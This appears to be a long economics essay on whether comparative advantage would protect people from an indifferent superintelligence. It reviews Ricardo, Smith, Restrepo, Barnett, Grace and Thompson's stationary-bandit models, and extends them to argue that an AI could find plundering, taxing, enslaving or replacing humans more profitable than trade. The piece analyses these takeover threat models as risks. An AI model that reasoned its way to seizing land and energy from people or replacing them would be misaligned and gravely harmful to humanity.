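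When resources are insecure, even the theorem's modest claim that trading is at least as good as not trading can fail. *Trade and insecure resources* (2015) shows this with two neighbouring countries that dispute a piece of land and can both sell to the rest of the world. If trade raises the price of crops that need a lot of land, the neighbours arm more heavily to win the land. At some prices, the extra weapons cost more than the trade brings in, so both countries would be better off if neither traded. Each may still choose to trade, because it would be even worse off if it refused while the other traded.

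The assumption about labour is easy to miss because Ricardo's example covers a single year, so he doesn't have to ask whether the 220 Englishmen earn enough to survive into the next. People whose labour is worth less than the food they need can starve even if every trade they make benefits both sides.

Ricardo considered what would happen if resources could move to whoever used them best. He wrote that, in his example, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would undoubtedly benefit if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and both the wine and the cloth were made there. If all 390 men worked in Portugal at Portuguese rates, they could make about 2.29 units of each good. If they stay at home and specialise, they make only 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. Trade is the better policy only because capital and labour don't move. Ricardo thought they stay because owners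 fear for capital that is out of their sight, and most people dislike leaving their own country to live under unfamiliar laws.

Neither feeling would hold back an AI. It could move land, energy and matter from human use to its own, and unlike Ricardo's capitalists, it wouldn't need to bring the workers along. It could also use those resources to make more copies of itself, whereas Portugal can't use English land to make more Portuguese workers.

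In the best defence of the trade argument in the comments under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reader argues that even if an AI could outproduce people at a given task, what matters is what else it could do with the effort. It may have projects so valuable that it would rather leave lesser work to people. This is correct as economics, but it makes the argument depend on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy or materials, it has a reason to seize the energy and materials that people use instead of trading with them. The defence works better if the AI lacks something that it can't make out of people's resources, but an AI able to copy itself is unlikely to lack labour or attention for long.

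Another reader in the same discussion doubts that an AI could deal with people easily. An AI that used human workers would have to monitor them, test what they made, wait for it and accept lower quality. The reader compares this to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, where the help might be worth less than nothing. In the earlier comparison between keeping and replacing people, D would exceed V. The first reader answers that nobody has shown these burdens to be so large, and that assuming they are is a poor way to refute a theorem. That is fair, but anyone who relies on the theorem also makes an assumption about how large the burdens are.

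### Does the theorem apply to horses?

Horses are the usual test case because people kept millions of them for labour until engines did the work better. *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked readers where the model fails.

Yudkowsky took up the example in 2024, writing that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that horses will escape the glue factory once cars arrive. Nor does it imply that Europeans who reach a new continent will do best by trading peacefully and leaving the inhabitants their land, since the inhabitants' labour may be worth less to them than the land. He makes the same point about sunlight. The Earth intercepts about as small a share of the Sun's light as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he valued it at more than that and couldn't get one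 more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, people could buy their sunlight from a superintelligence only if they made more of what it values with that light than it could make itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd. He traces the mistake to the assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing, when a horse's labour may be worth less than the hay it needs to live.

LessWrong user Sherrinford replied in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* that these statements are true but confusing. The claim that trade makes nobody worse off compares trading with living on one's own, and that comparison makes sense only for parties who own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. On this view, the theorem does not apply to creatures in their position, so horses are not a counterexample to it.

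Sherrinford illustrates the difference with an evil double of Ricardo in a mirror universe, where the dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there will make. The dictator could still use comparative advantage to divide the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on the dictator's preferences. A party's outside option, meaning what it gets if it doesn't trade, is self-sufficiency in Ricardo's model but death in the mirror universe.

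Sherrinford notes that Ricardo's model implies Europeans could enrich themselves by trading peacefully on the new continent. But they might gain even more by taking the land, and a group that respects its neighbours' property while the two are evenly matched may stop when it grows stronger. Conquerors sometimes take both the land and the labour. Sherrinford adds that if people made better use of sunlight than a superintelligence, it could probably force them to work. When a reader objected that a superintelligence would have far better uses for the light, Sherrinford agreed that it would probably want neither trade nor forced labour.

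Both writers accept that the theorem gives horses no protection, so their dispute is partly about wording. But they identify separate dangers. A horse that belongs to nobody and can refuse any job, but has no pasture, meets Sherrinford's condition of self-ownership. Trading leaves it no worse off than it would be alone, yet it will starve if nobody offers it enough hay. A second horse does work worth twice its hay, but its owner could earn more by using its field for something else. That horse may still be slaughtered, because it has no say in the matter.

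Humanity as a whole is better placed than either horse because it holds land that can feed it. If an AI left people that land, most of them could survive without selling the AI anything. Sherrinford's condition therefore matters first for human survival, and an argument can't establish that condition if it starts by assuming it.

### Ricardo on machinery

People who cite Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage for reassurance about machines seldom mention that he changed his mind about machinery in a later chapter of the book that set it out. He had believed that labour-saving machinery benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while workers changed jobs, but he came to think it was "often very injurious" to labourers.

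His example is a capitalist with a business worth £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and equipment, and £13,000 goes each year on supporting workers. They produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. Then the capitalist has half the workers spend a year building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the necessaries, which leaves £5,500 to support workers the next year instead of £13,000. His income need not fall, and as long as his profit is safe, he has no reason to care that the total output of necessaries has halved.

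Ricardo then describes a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would bring a greater return if he fed it to horses. He makes the change, although it is against the men's interest. The horses are the superior technology here, and they replace the men by eating their food. This is consistent with Ricardo's chapter on trade, because England and Portugal each keep their own resources whatever the other does, whereas the farm workers live on food that belongs to the farmer.

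Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought that real inventions came gradually and drew mostly on new savings rather than on funds that already supported workers. If machines raised output enough, every class would gain. Machines would also make goods cheaper, so their owners could save and invest more out of the same profits and create new jobs, and the rich might spend part of their income on servants. These gains reach workers only because the people who own the machines still need human labour or enjoy being served. An indifferent AI would not enjoy being served, and it would spend its surplus on human labour only if that served its goal better than another machine would.

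## The cost of keeping a person compared with replacing one

In Ricardo's example, a farmer dismisses fifty men because he gets more from feeding their food to horses. An indifferent AI would face a similar choice about everyone. The trade argument works only if people's labour is worth more to the AI than what it could otherwise make with the food, fuel and land they use.

### Why a busy AI might leave work to people

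In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may someday do every job better than people can. His much-debated argument is that most people could still have well-paid work, much of it similar to what they do now.

Smith starts with the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway to save time for deals. For AI, he thinks the scarce resource is computing power instead of time. Every use of AI takes some of the limited amount available at any moment, while human brains and muscles need none.

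Suppose a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 an hour by running an AI doctor, or $2,000 an hour by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour. Running the AI doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the computing power goes to engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI doctor would produce five times as much.

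Many readers objected that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that cheaper AI makes society richer and so increases demand for AI, which keeps raising the value of its best uses. He argues that some jobs will be better left to people as long as someone has to choose where to use AI.

Later work supports parts of this. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models firms that give a task to AI only if the full cost, including failed attempts and human review, is no higher than a person's. When computing gets more expensive, firms leave more tasks to people. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the participants note that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although better chips now exist and the world has far more computing power. They attribute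 this to smarter models, which have made each chip more useful. But they add that for decades the share of the economy spent on computing fell even as the number of transistors grew enormously, because people ran out of valuable uses for computing almost as fast as they produced more of it.

Smith's claim therefore depends on a steady supply of new uses for AI. A human economy may not provide one, but a paperclip maximiser would, because it could always make more paperclips. Computing is also still scarce compared with human labour. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

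### When AI competes for energy

As Smith acknowledges, the argument works only if AI is short of something that people don't need. People need energy, so if AI's owners could make more computing power just by using more of it, they might bid up the price until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith accepts that it could then make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He compares this to farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short, and to the cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

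Suppose the resources that keep the doctor alive for an hour could instead supply more than a tenth of a unit of computing power. That computing power would produce more than $200 if used for engineering, so anyone who cared only about output would take the resources from her, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine. A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly concludes that if AI can fully replace people and needs fewer physical resources, people's comparative advantage exists only in theory, and that in practice it would make more sense to use their resources to produce more AI labour.

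Smith thinks the exception may never matter, partly because governments would probably limit or tax AI's energy use before they let their citizens starve. He also cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that other bottlenecks limit the supply of computing, and that people don't need these resources to live.

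An indifferent AI beyond the reach of law would remove the first of these protections. Smith writes about wages under human law and assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. He lists AI coming to own itself as a separate worry. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy", and presented the essay as a case for some kind of legal limit on data centres. So even on Smith's account, people's safety depends partly on a rule that the AI has to obey.

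### Why wages approach the cost of a machine

Smith points readers to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which formally models what happens to wages as AI learns to do everything. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do those up to a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is worth little without more of the others. Korinek and Suh measure capital, which includes computers and robots, in units that each do as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.

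As long as machines can do only some of the tasks, people specialise in the rest. A shortage of labour holds production back, so wages are higher than the return on capital. This changes when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Beyond that point, too few tasks remain for people alone, and some workers have to compete with machines. No firm will pay a worker more than it pays for a machine that does the same work, so wages fall to the return on capital. If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. In one example with that ratio, total wages start to drop when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and they fall by about 85 per cent.

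In the model, wages can also rise forever if machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough for investment to keep up. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight, investment runs into diminishing returns, and wages fall to the return on capital even if machines can never do the last few tasks. That return settles at a level that covers wear on the machines and rewards savers for waiting, regardless of the price of food.

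Korinek and Suh also cast doubt on Smith's second reason for optimism. They agree that chips and the equipment for making them are likely to be bottlenecks in the short term, but point out that both can be reproduced. They suggest that in the longer term, the ultimate scarce resource may be matter or energy. People need both to live, so the bottlenecks Smith relies on may protect them only for a time.

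Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar result by measuring labour in units of computing. He assumes that a finite amount of computing will eventually be enough to replicate any kind of valuable work, and that the total amount of computing will grow without limit. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to that work, and α is the computing power that replaces one unit of labour. Some work, such as producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The supply of human labour is fixed in the model, so machines eventually take on all such work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. The value of a worker is then the value of the computing power the worker saves:

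wage = A × α

where A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. If the computing power that could replace an hour of someone's work would add $5 to output elsewhere, that person earns $5 an hour. Some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, may remain entirely human, but they pay less than this formula gives. If they paid more, it would be worth automating them.

Restrepo agrees with Smith that scarce computing keeps wages above zero, but he argues that labour's share of all income shrinks towards nothing. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, ten billion people would contribute only about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

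He also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, total output couldn't rise, because a competitive economy already arranges production efficiently. The workers must therefore already be earning at least what they would produce in the zone. Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Even then, he says, people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But an indifferent AI could take the land, leaving people with no zone to move to and no rent to live on.

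In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think workers are much less certain to benefit, even under human law. Shortages of materials such as rare minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. To get Restrepo's results, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They add that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that workers no longer receive the full value of what they contribute.

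### Nothing holds the wage above subsistence

In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AI would remove this limit. AI workers could replace the people who died, which would keep wages down to the cost of running an AI worker. That could be less than the cost of feeding a person, since an AI doesn't get tired or lose concentration and might do more work with the same energy.

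Barnett uses a standard formula for output, which can be written as

Y = T · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Nᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where T is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital and N is land. Land can't increase. If c is 0.1, doubling both labour and capital lowers the wage by about 7 per cent, and it takes about 33 doublings to reduce it to a tenth. Better technology can outweigh this effect, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he doubts that it can continue forever, because growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

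He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his own guesses, since the formula can't produce such probabilities. He says he isn't predicting starvation, because people might live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. An indifferent AI, though, would have no reason to continue any of these.

The timing depends on how quickly it becomes cheap to replace a person. A study cited by Thompson and colleagues estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI reports a faster decline on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill, where the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The two findings are compatible because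 a benchmark is much easier to automate than a whole job, especially one that needs a robot. Together they suggest that office workers may lose their cost advantage well before plumbers do.

### The field that feeds one person

A rough calculation gives an idea of what a person's food supply might be worth to an AI as energy. The sunlight estimate that Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite comes to about 116 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The other inputs here are round numbers assumed for illustration. Suppose that 2,000 square metres of cropland feed one person, that solar panels cover half of that ground and turn a fifth of the light they catch into electricity, and that an AI chip needs 1,000 watts, including cooling. The average power is then

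2,000 × 116 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 23,000 watts

The panels would power about 23 chips. Food from the same field supplies a person with about 100 watts, so the panels would deliver roughly 230 times as much usable energy.

It is less clear that 23 chips could do more than a person. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform 2.3 × 10¹⁶, which is about twice the lower estimate for the brain that Restrepo cites and about one forty-third of the higher one. Counting operations is a crude way to compare abilities, and somebody has to build and maintain the chips. On these figures, people might still be worth feeding today. But if chips became 43 times as efficient, they would match even the higher estimate, without getting tired or needing houses and hospitals.

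An AI would presumably cover deserts with solar panels before it used farmland, but if its goal were open-ended, it would have no reason to leave the farmland alone.

### How people differ from horses

Smith gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply after motor vehicles arrived even though they had a comparative advantage in pulling things. According to Smith, the scarce resources were city land for stables and the human time it took to raise and look after horses. Feed wasn't the main problem, since calories were getting cheaper. Once people had motor vehicles, they could make more money by using the land and time for something else.

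The analogy with horses is imperfect. Horses couldn't opt out of trade, save for a bad year or vote to limit cars, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. People can make all of these choices for themselves under human law, which is a good reason to doubt that ordinary automation will do to them what cars did to horses. But property and votes protect people from an AI that ignores the law only if people can enforce them.

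Imas suggests a different reason why people might not share the fate of horses. Customers sometimes care that a person did the work, whereas nobody cared whether a horse or an engine pulled the cart. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, he describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a human had made it than if AI had. They offered much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, apparently because it no longer felt like a connection with the artist. The number of copies didn't affect bids for the AI-made print.

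This taste for human work could support many jobs in a human economy. Imas also notes that although machines took over the jobs of Ricardo's time, employment among people of prime working age is higher in 2026 than in any other year except 2000. Automation made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on services from other people. But as the interview points out, machines have no preference for coffee made by a human barista.

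*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies other advantages people have for now, including checking AI's work in areas that are hard to measure and deciding what AI should aim for. It calls these advantages precarious because AI is also improving measurement tools. A misaligned AI already has its own aim, so it wouldn't need people to choose one. It might still value their checks, but only until it could check its work more cheaply itself.

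### Grace's ants

Sceptics of the trade argument often say that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do useful work that people can't get by force, so the reason isn't the one usually implied, that weak creatures have nothing worth buying or that the strong can simply take what they have. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, spy, or carry glue into small cracks. Attacking a colony would gain people only some dirt and a few crumbs.

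Grace also estimates the cost of hiring ants. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so she supposes $5 a day might be enough. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. A colony could therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise to pay them, and the ants may lack the memory to keep a bargain. AI can talk to people, so this communication obstacle wouldn't apply. She adds that trade needn't involve difficult ideas, since just telling ants that they will be safe if they leave the house would help a great deal.

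Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's model could be seen as formalizing the hope that even a far superior AI would find something worth buying from people. Grace is right that weakness doesn't make a creature useless and that force can't replace every kind of trade. But an AI that could talk to people would still have to wait for their work, check it and combine it with its own.

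These costs can outweigh a person's advantage at a task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps and shows that a firm may give a step to AI even if a person would do it more cheaply. When AI also does the steps on either side, letting it work straight through can save more than the person's cheaper labour would. Depending on what the neighbouring steps cost, this can hold however large the person's advantage is. The model concerns human firms using AI, but an AI that employed people would have a similar reason not to give a person a step in the middle of its own work.

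Grace's ants also use little that people want. Their dirt and crumbs are worth almost nothing to anyone else, so even a small service from the ants would be worth more than what people could gain by taking them. Humans occupy farmland and use large amounts of energy, so their work would have to be worth much more to justify keeping them. They would also have to compete with machines that the AI could design for each job. If people could build a robot that swept the cafeteria for $1 a day, they would have little reason to pay ants $5, however well the two species could communicate.

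Even an offer to spare ants if they leave the house works only because the ants have somewhere else to go. An AI that wanted all the land might prefer that people leave without a fight, but it would have nowhere to send them.

Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but she doubts that this must happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. An AI might be able to overpower humanity while it still relied on people for many jobs. By her argument, it would then have a good reason to keep at least the people who do those jobs.

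## Taxing people's output instead of killing them

An AI that still relied on people for many jobs could let them go on farming, mining and manufacturing, and take a share of what they made instead of paying them. Rulers throughout history have taxed much weaker subjects in this way. Such taxation is the basis of the strongest economic case against the standard reply. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a revision of his 2025 paper, the economist Henry Thompson makes this case for a series of situations, each worse for people than the last.

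### Why a bandit might settle down

Thompson's central idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) asked why people in 1920s China would prefer a warlord to ordinary bandits. Warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the proceeds. But one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large force under a leader known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

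A roving bandit takes what he can find and leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out can do better by taking only part of each year's output, because his subjects then have a reason to produce more. He also gains by stopping anyone from killing or maiming them. Olson calls this ruler a stationary bandit and calls his stake in his subjects' output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any rise in income will keep spending on law and order as long as each extra dollar raises total income by more than three dollars.

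The same self-interest leads the ruler to set taxes very high. Suppose people would produce 100 units if untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by one unit. At a rate of 50 per cent, they produce 50 units and the ruler gets 25. At 80 per cent, they produce 20 and he gets 16. He stops at 50 per cent because a higher rate would bring in less. If he expects to lose power soon, he will confiscate any property worth more than the taxes he could collect on it before then.

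The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats rulers too much like profit-maximisers, and that Stalin and Mao were not profit-maximisers. This objection is weaker for an AI that maximises expected goal achievement, since it fits Olson's assumption better than any human dictator. A more serious problem is that Olson's rulers had no better use for a country than to tax its people. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, in contrast to a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers also slaughter their cattle, and a rancher who can earn more from wheat may plough up the pasture.

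### People who can punish the AI or leave it

Thompson's example is a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc, which people own. He first supposes that people can still punish it. The AI would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but a government could take the zinc back, fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power or cut off its internet access. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects people to carry out the threat, and they will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than by accepting the theft. Suppose the stolen zinc is worth 10 units to them. If they would lose 4 units by punishing the AI, the threat is credible and the AI trades. If they would lose 15, they will let the theft go, and the AI, foreseeing this, steals.

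Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. Each AI can take what it likes within its own territory but can't rob the others. If the local AI steals too much, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, where they would lose less. The local AI may therefore "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for subjects by robbing them less.

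This protection works only if a rival wants the refugees. Thompson suggests that a rival might steal less because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing. But a rival that could get more zinc from the same ground with machines would have no reason to take people in. Thompson acknowledges that the AIs might also collude, or that one might become much stronger than the rest.

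### A lone AI with a lasting stake

People then have nowhere to go, and Thompson relies on Olson's idea of encompassing interest. Each year, the AI can trade with people, tax them or plunder them. Taxing is better for the AI than trading, because it gets zinc without paying for it. So Thompson still defends the conclusion that people would survive, but his reason here is that the AI would tax them, not that it would trade with them.

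Let S be the one-off haul from taking everything, T the yearly tax, and s the smaller amount that the AI can take each year after plundering people. The yearly take falls because people have lost their equipment or their reason to work. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit next year is worth to it compared with a unit now. Taxing people forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and plundering them is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good as plunder when

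δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 20 and s is 2. The AI will tax people if δ is at least 80/98, or about 0.82. By taxing, it gives up 80 units in the first year and gains 18 in every later year. That is a return of 22.5 per cent a year, which only a very impatient AI would turn down.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people produce more when they can count on keeping the rest. Some researchers suggest building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that, on his model, a powerful AI of this kind would be more likely to plunder.

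An AI that could live a long time may still act impatiently. Suppose an AI cares about every year equally but has a one in four chance each year of losing control to people or to another AI. Income a year from now is then worth only three quarters as much to it as income today, so δ is in effect 0.75 and it will plunder, like Olson's ruler who expects to fall from power.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future taxes to protect, so if people produce a surplus, it will steal the surplus. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. That leaves little to steal, and if the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't yet exist. It will do so if

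β ≥ I / E

where E is what the trade is worth to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β measures its patience while it waits for delivery. If the trade is worth 100 and ignoring people is worth 60, the AI pays when β is at least 0.6.

The result depends on a change in how Thompson ranks the AI's options. In the tax model, the AI gets more from robbing people it has already plundered than from trade. In this model, it gets more from trade than from robbing people who produce only for themselves. Both rankings can be right only if people who deliberately hold back their work leave the AI less to steal than people it has already plundered.

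Thompson takes this model from the economist Peter Leeson, who used it to explain trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) draws on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber to sell on the coast. They controlled the supply of guns and could have robbed many of the villages they visited. The villagers kept their stocks low and gathered rubber or wax only after a caravan had paid for it. They usually asked for goods like alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which they would use up before the caravan could return and seize them. Their debts also protected them, because a caravan that was owed ivory wanted its debtors alive and had a reason to deter other caravans from attacking them.

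But villagers couldn't make themselves or their livestock disappear. Credit therefore gave little protection against middlemen who came for slaves. Leeson finds that the travellers seldom mentioned credit agreements in the first half of the century, when the slave trade was more important. The agreements became common later, as ivory, rubber and wax took the place of slaves. For a village that held much of its wealth in people and animals, credit worked only with caravans for which

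δ > W / E

where δ is again patience, E is the value of the trade to the caravan, and W is the value of what it could steal at once. If E is 100 and W is 80, the caravan's δ must be above 0.8. If W is more than 100, no caravan is patient enough. Villages in this position charged the caravans tribute, so that the patient ones compensated them for losses to the violent ones.

An AI that wanted only zinc that people had not yet mined might have to pay them for it, like a caravan that wanted ivory. But people can't withhold the land they live on or the matter in their bodies. If the AI wanted those, W could be very large, and people couldn't reduce it by refusing to work.

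### When the AI can replace its taxpayers

Thompson's model of the lone AI also leaves out what else the AI could do with the land. Some people must survive plunder, since the AI keeps collecting s from them every year. The model therefore compares two ways of exploiting people and omits the option of replacing them with something else. The following extension of Thompson's formula, which is not in his paper, adds that option.

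Suppose that after taking everything, the AI uses people's land, energy and equipment for machines that yield R a year. R takes the place of s in the inequality:

δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

If S is 100 and T is 20, the AI still gives up 80 units in the first year by taxing people. As the machines improve, it gets less in return.

| Yearly yield after seizure | Extra income each later year from taxing | Yearly return on the 80 units | Lowest δ at which taxing wins |
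|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Thompson's s) | 18 | 22.5% | about 0.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5% | about 0.89 |
| 15 | 5 | 6.25% | about 0.94 |
| 18 | 2 | 2.5% | about 0.98 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | none |

Once R reaches T, taxing never wins, because the AI would be giving up the haul for nothing.

These figures assume that conversion uses no resources. Suppose instead that it uses up 90 units in the first year and that the machines yield 30 a year from then on. The AI then gets 10 units from replacing people in the first year, compared with 20 from taxing them, but replacement yields 10 more than taxing in every later year. Replacement therefore beats taxing when δ is above 0.5. A more patient AI has more reason to replace people here, whereas patience favoured taxing them when the alternative was plunder.

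On these figures, taxing people is never the AI's best policy, however patient it is. If δ is below about 0.76, the AI does best by plundering people and leaving the survivors to produce what they can, and if δ is higher, it does best by replacing them.

If conversion takes more, say 500 units, taxing beats both alternatives when δ is between about 0.82 and 0.98. But the AI wouldn't have to tax people forever. It could replace them once better technology lowered that number enough.

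Thompson concludes that full predation requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But if the AI can replace people with machines, impatience is no longer necessary, because even a patient AI could destroy people if their taxes were worth less to it than what the machines would yield.

### Thompson's defence, and an alien who wants gold

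Thompson gives a reason to think people would remain worth taxing. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, its processing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. It would then leave zinc production to people and tax their output.

Thompson's argument is Noah Smith's argument about scarce computing power, with people paying tax instead of earning wages. Like Smith's, it fails if the AI can get more processing power by using the resources that sustain people. It also assumes that producing zinc without people would take up the superintelligence's own attention. A simple mining machine might need very little of that attention once the AI had designed it, whereas people would need watching for as long as the AI taxed them. The argument is strongest for an AI that has just taken over and has few robots and chips. It weakens as the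 AI builds more, unless people's work is still worth more than the resources they use.

The blogger Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, makes a similar case for taxation with a thought experiment. An alien called Fnargl comes to Earth to rule it for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as possible. He cares about people roughly as much as people care about bacteria. Nobody can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers.

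Fnargl would get the most gold by letting an ordinary economy run and taxing it. If he sent everyone to the gold mines, nobody would be left to produce the miners' food and shovels, or to build mechanical diggers that would speed up their work. He would also want fair courts and predictable taxes, because people produce less when they fear losing their property or their lives. Moldbug infers that Fnargl's interests would be surprisingly close to those of his subjects, at least until the thousand years were nearly over.

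The example is a good argument that an indifferent ruler with unlimited power to kill need not want everyone dead. However, killing is the only power Fnargl has. He can't even walk, so people have to carry him, and he can't build a mine. If he had robots that could use the Earth's land and energy to extract more gold than he collected in tax, he would have a reason to start killing people. A superintelligence would have similar motives, but it could presumably build such robots.

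### What taxed people would keep

Thompson accepts that his argument allows for slavery. If the AI owned everything people produced, it would be a "rational slave-owner" instead of a rational autocrat. It would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these increased what it could extract over time. Thompson takes some comfort from this, because torture that reduced output would also leave the AI with less. But the same reasoning would permit cruelty that increased output.

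Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to make up for the effort of guarding him. An AI could probably guard people with much less effort, but it would still need them to produce a surplus. Slaves would therefore be no safer from replacement than taxpayers.

Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find the money. But being willing to pay doesn't mean people have anything the AI wants. A self-sufficient AI is the hardest to bribe, and the price could be very high if the pollution came from something essential to its goal.

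### Settlers and Native Americans

Thompson cites several historical studies of cooperation without a state to enforce it, including Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994). *Raid or Trade?* models how white settlers and Native Americans dealt with competing claims to land. In the model, the two sides fight or negotiate depending on which takes fewer resources. Better weapons reduce the resources a side needs to fight, and clear land rights reduce those needed to negotiate, because each side knows who can sell what.

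Their data show that bargaining lasted for decades and then collapsed. In a summary reproduced in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the journalist John Tierney writes that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army expanded during the Civil War, battles became much more common and treaties ceased.

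Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards, soldiers took the risks and the whole country paid. According to the Mises Institute, the two economists allowed for population change and newly settled land, and estimated that establishing the army added almost 12 battles a year. They estimated that the build-up before and during the Civil War added around 25 a year.

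The army's effect is harder to isolate because other things also changed as the frontier moved west. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* notes that most eastern tribes farmed land they had clear rights to. The Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it harder for them to enforce a claim to any particular area and for settlers to negotiate over it. The army also created officers whose careers depended on further fighting.

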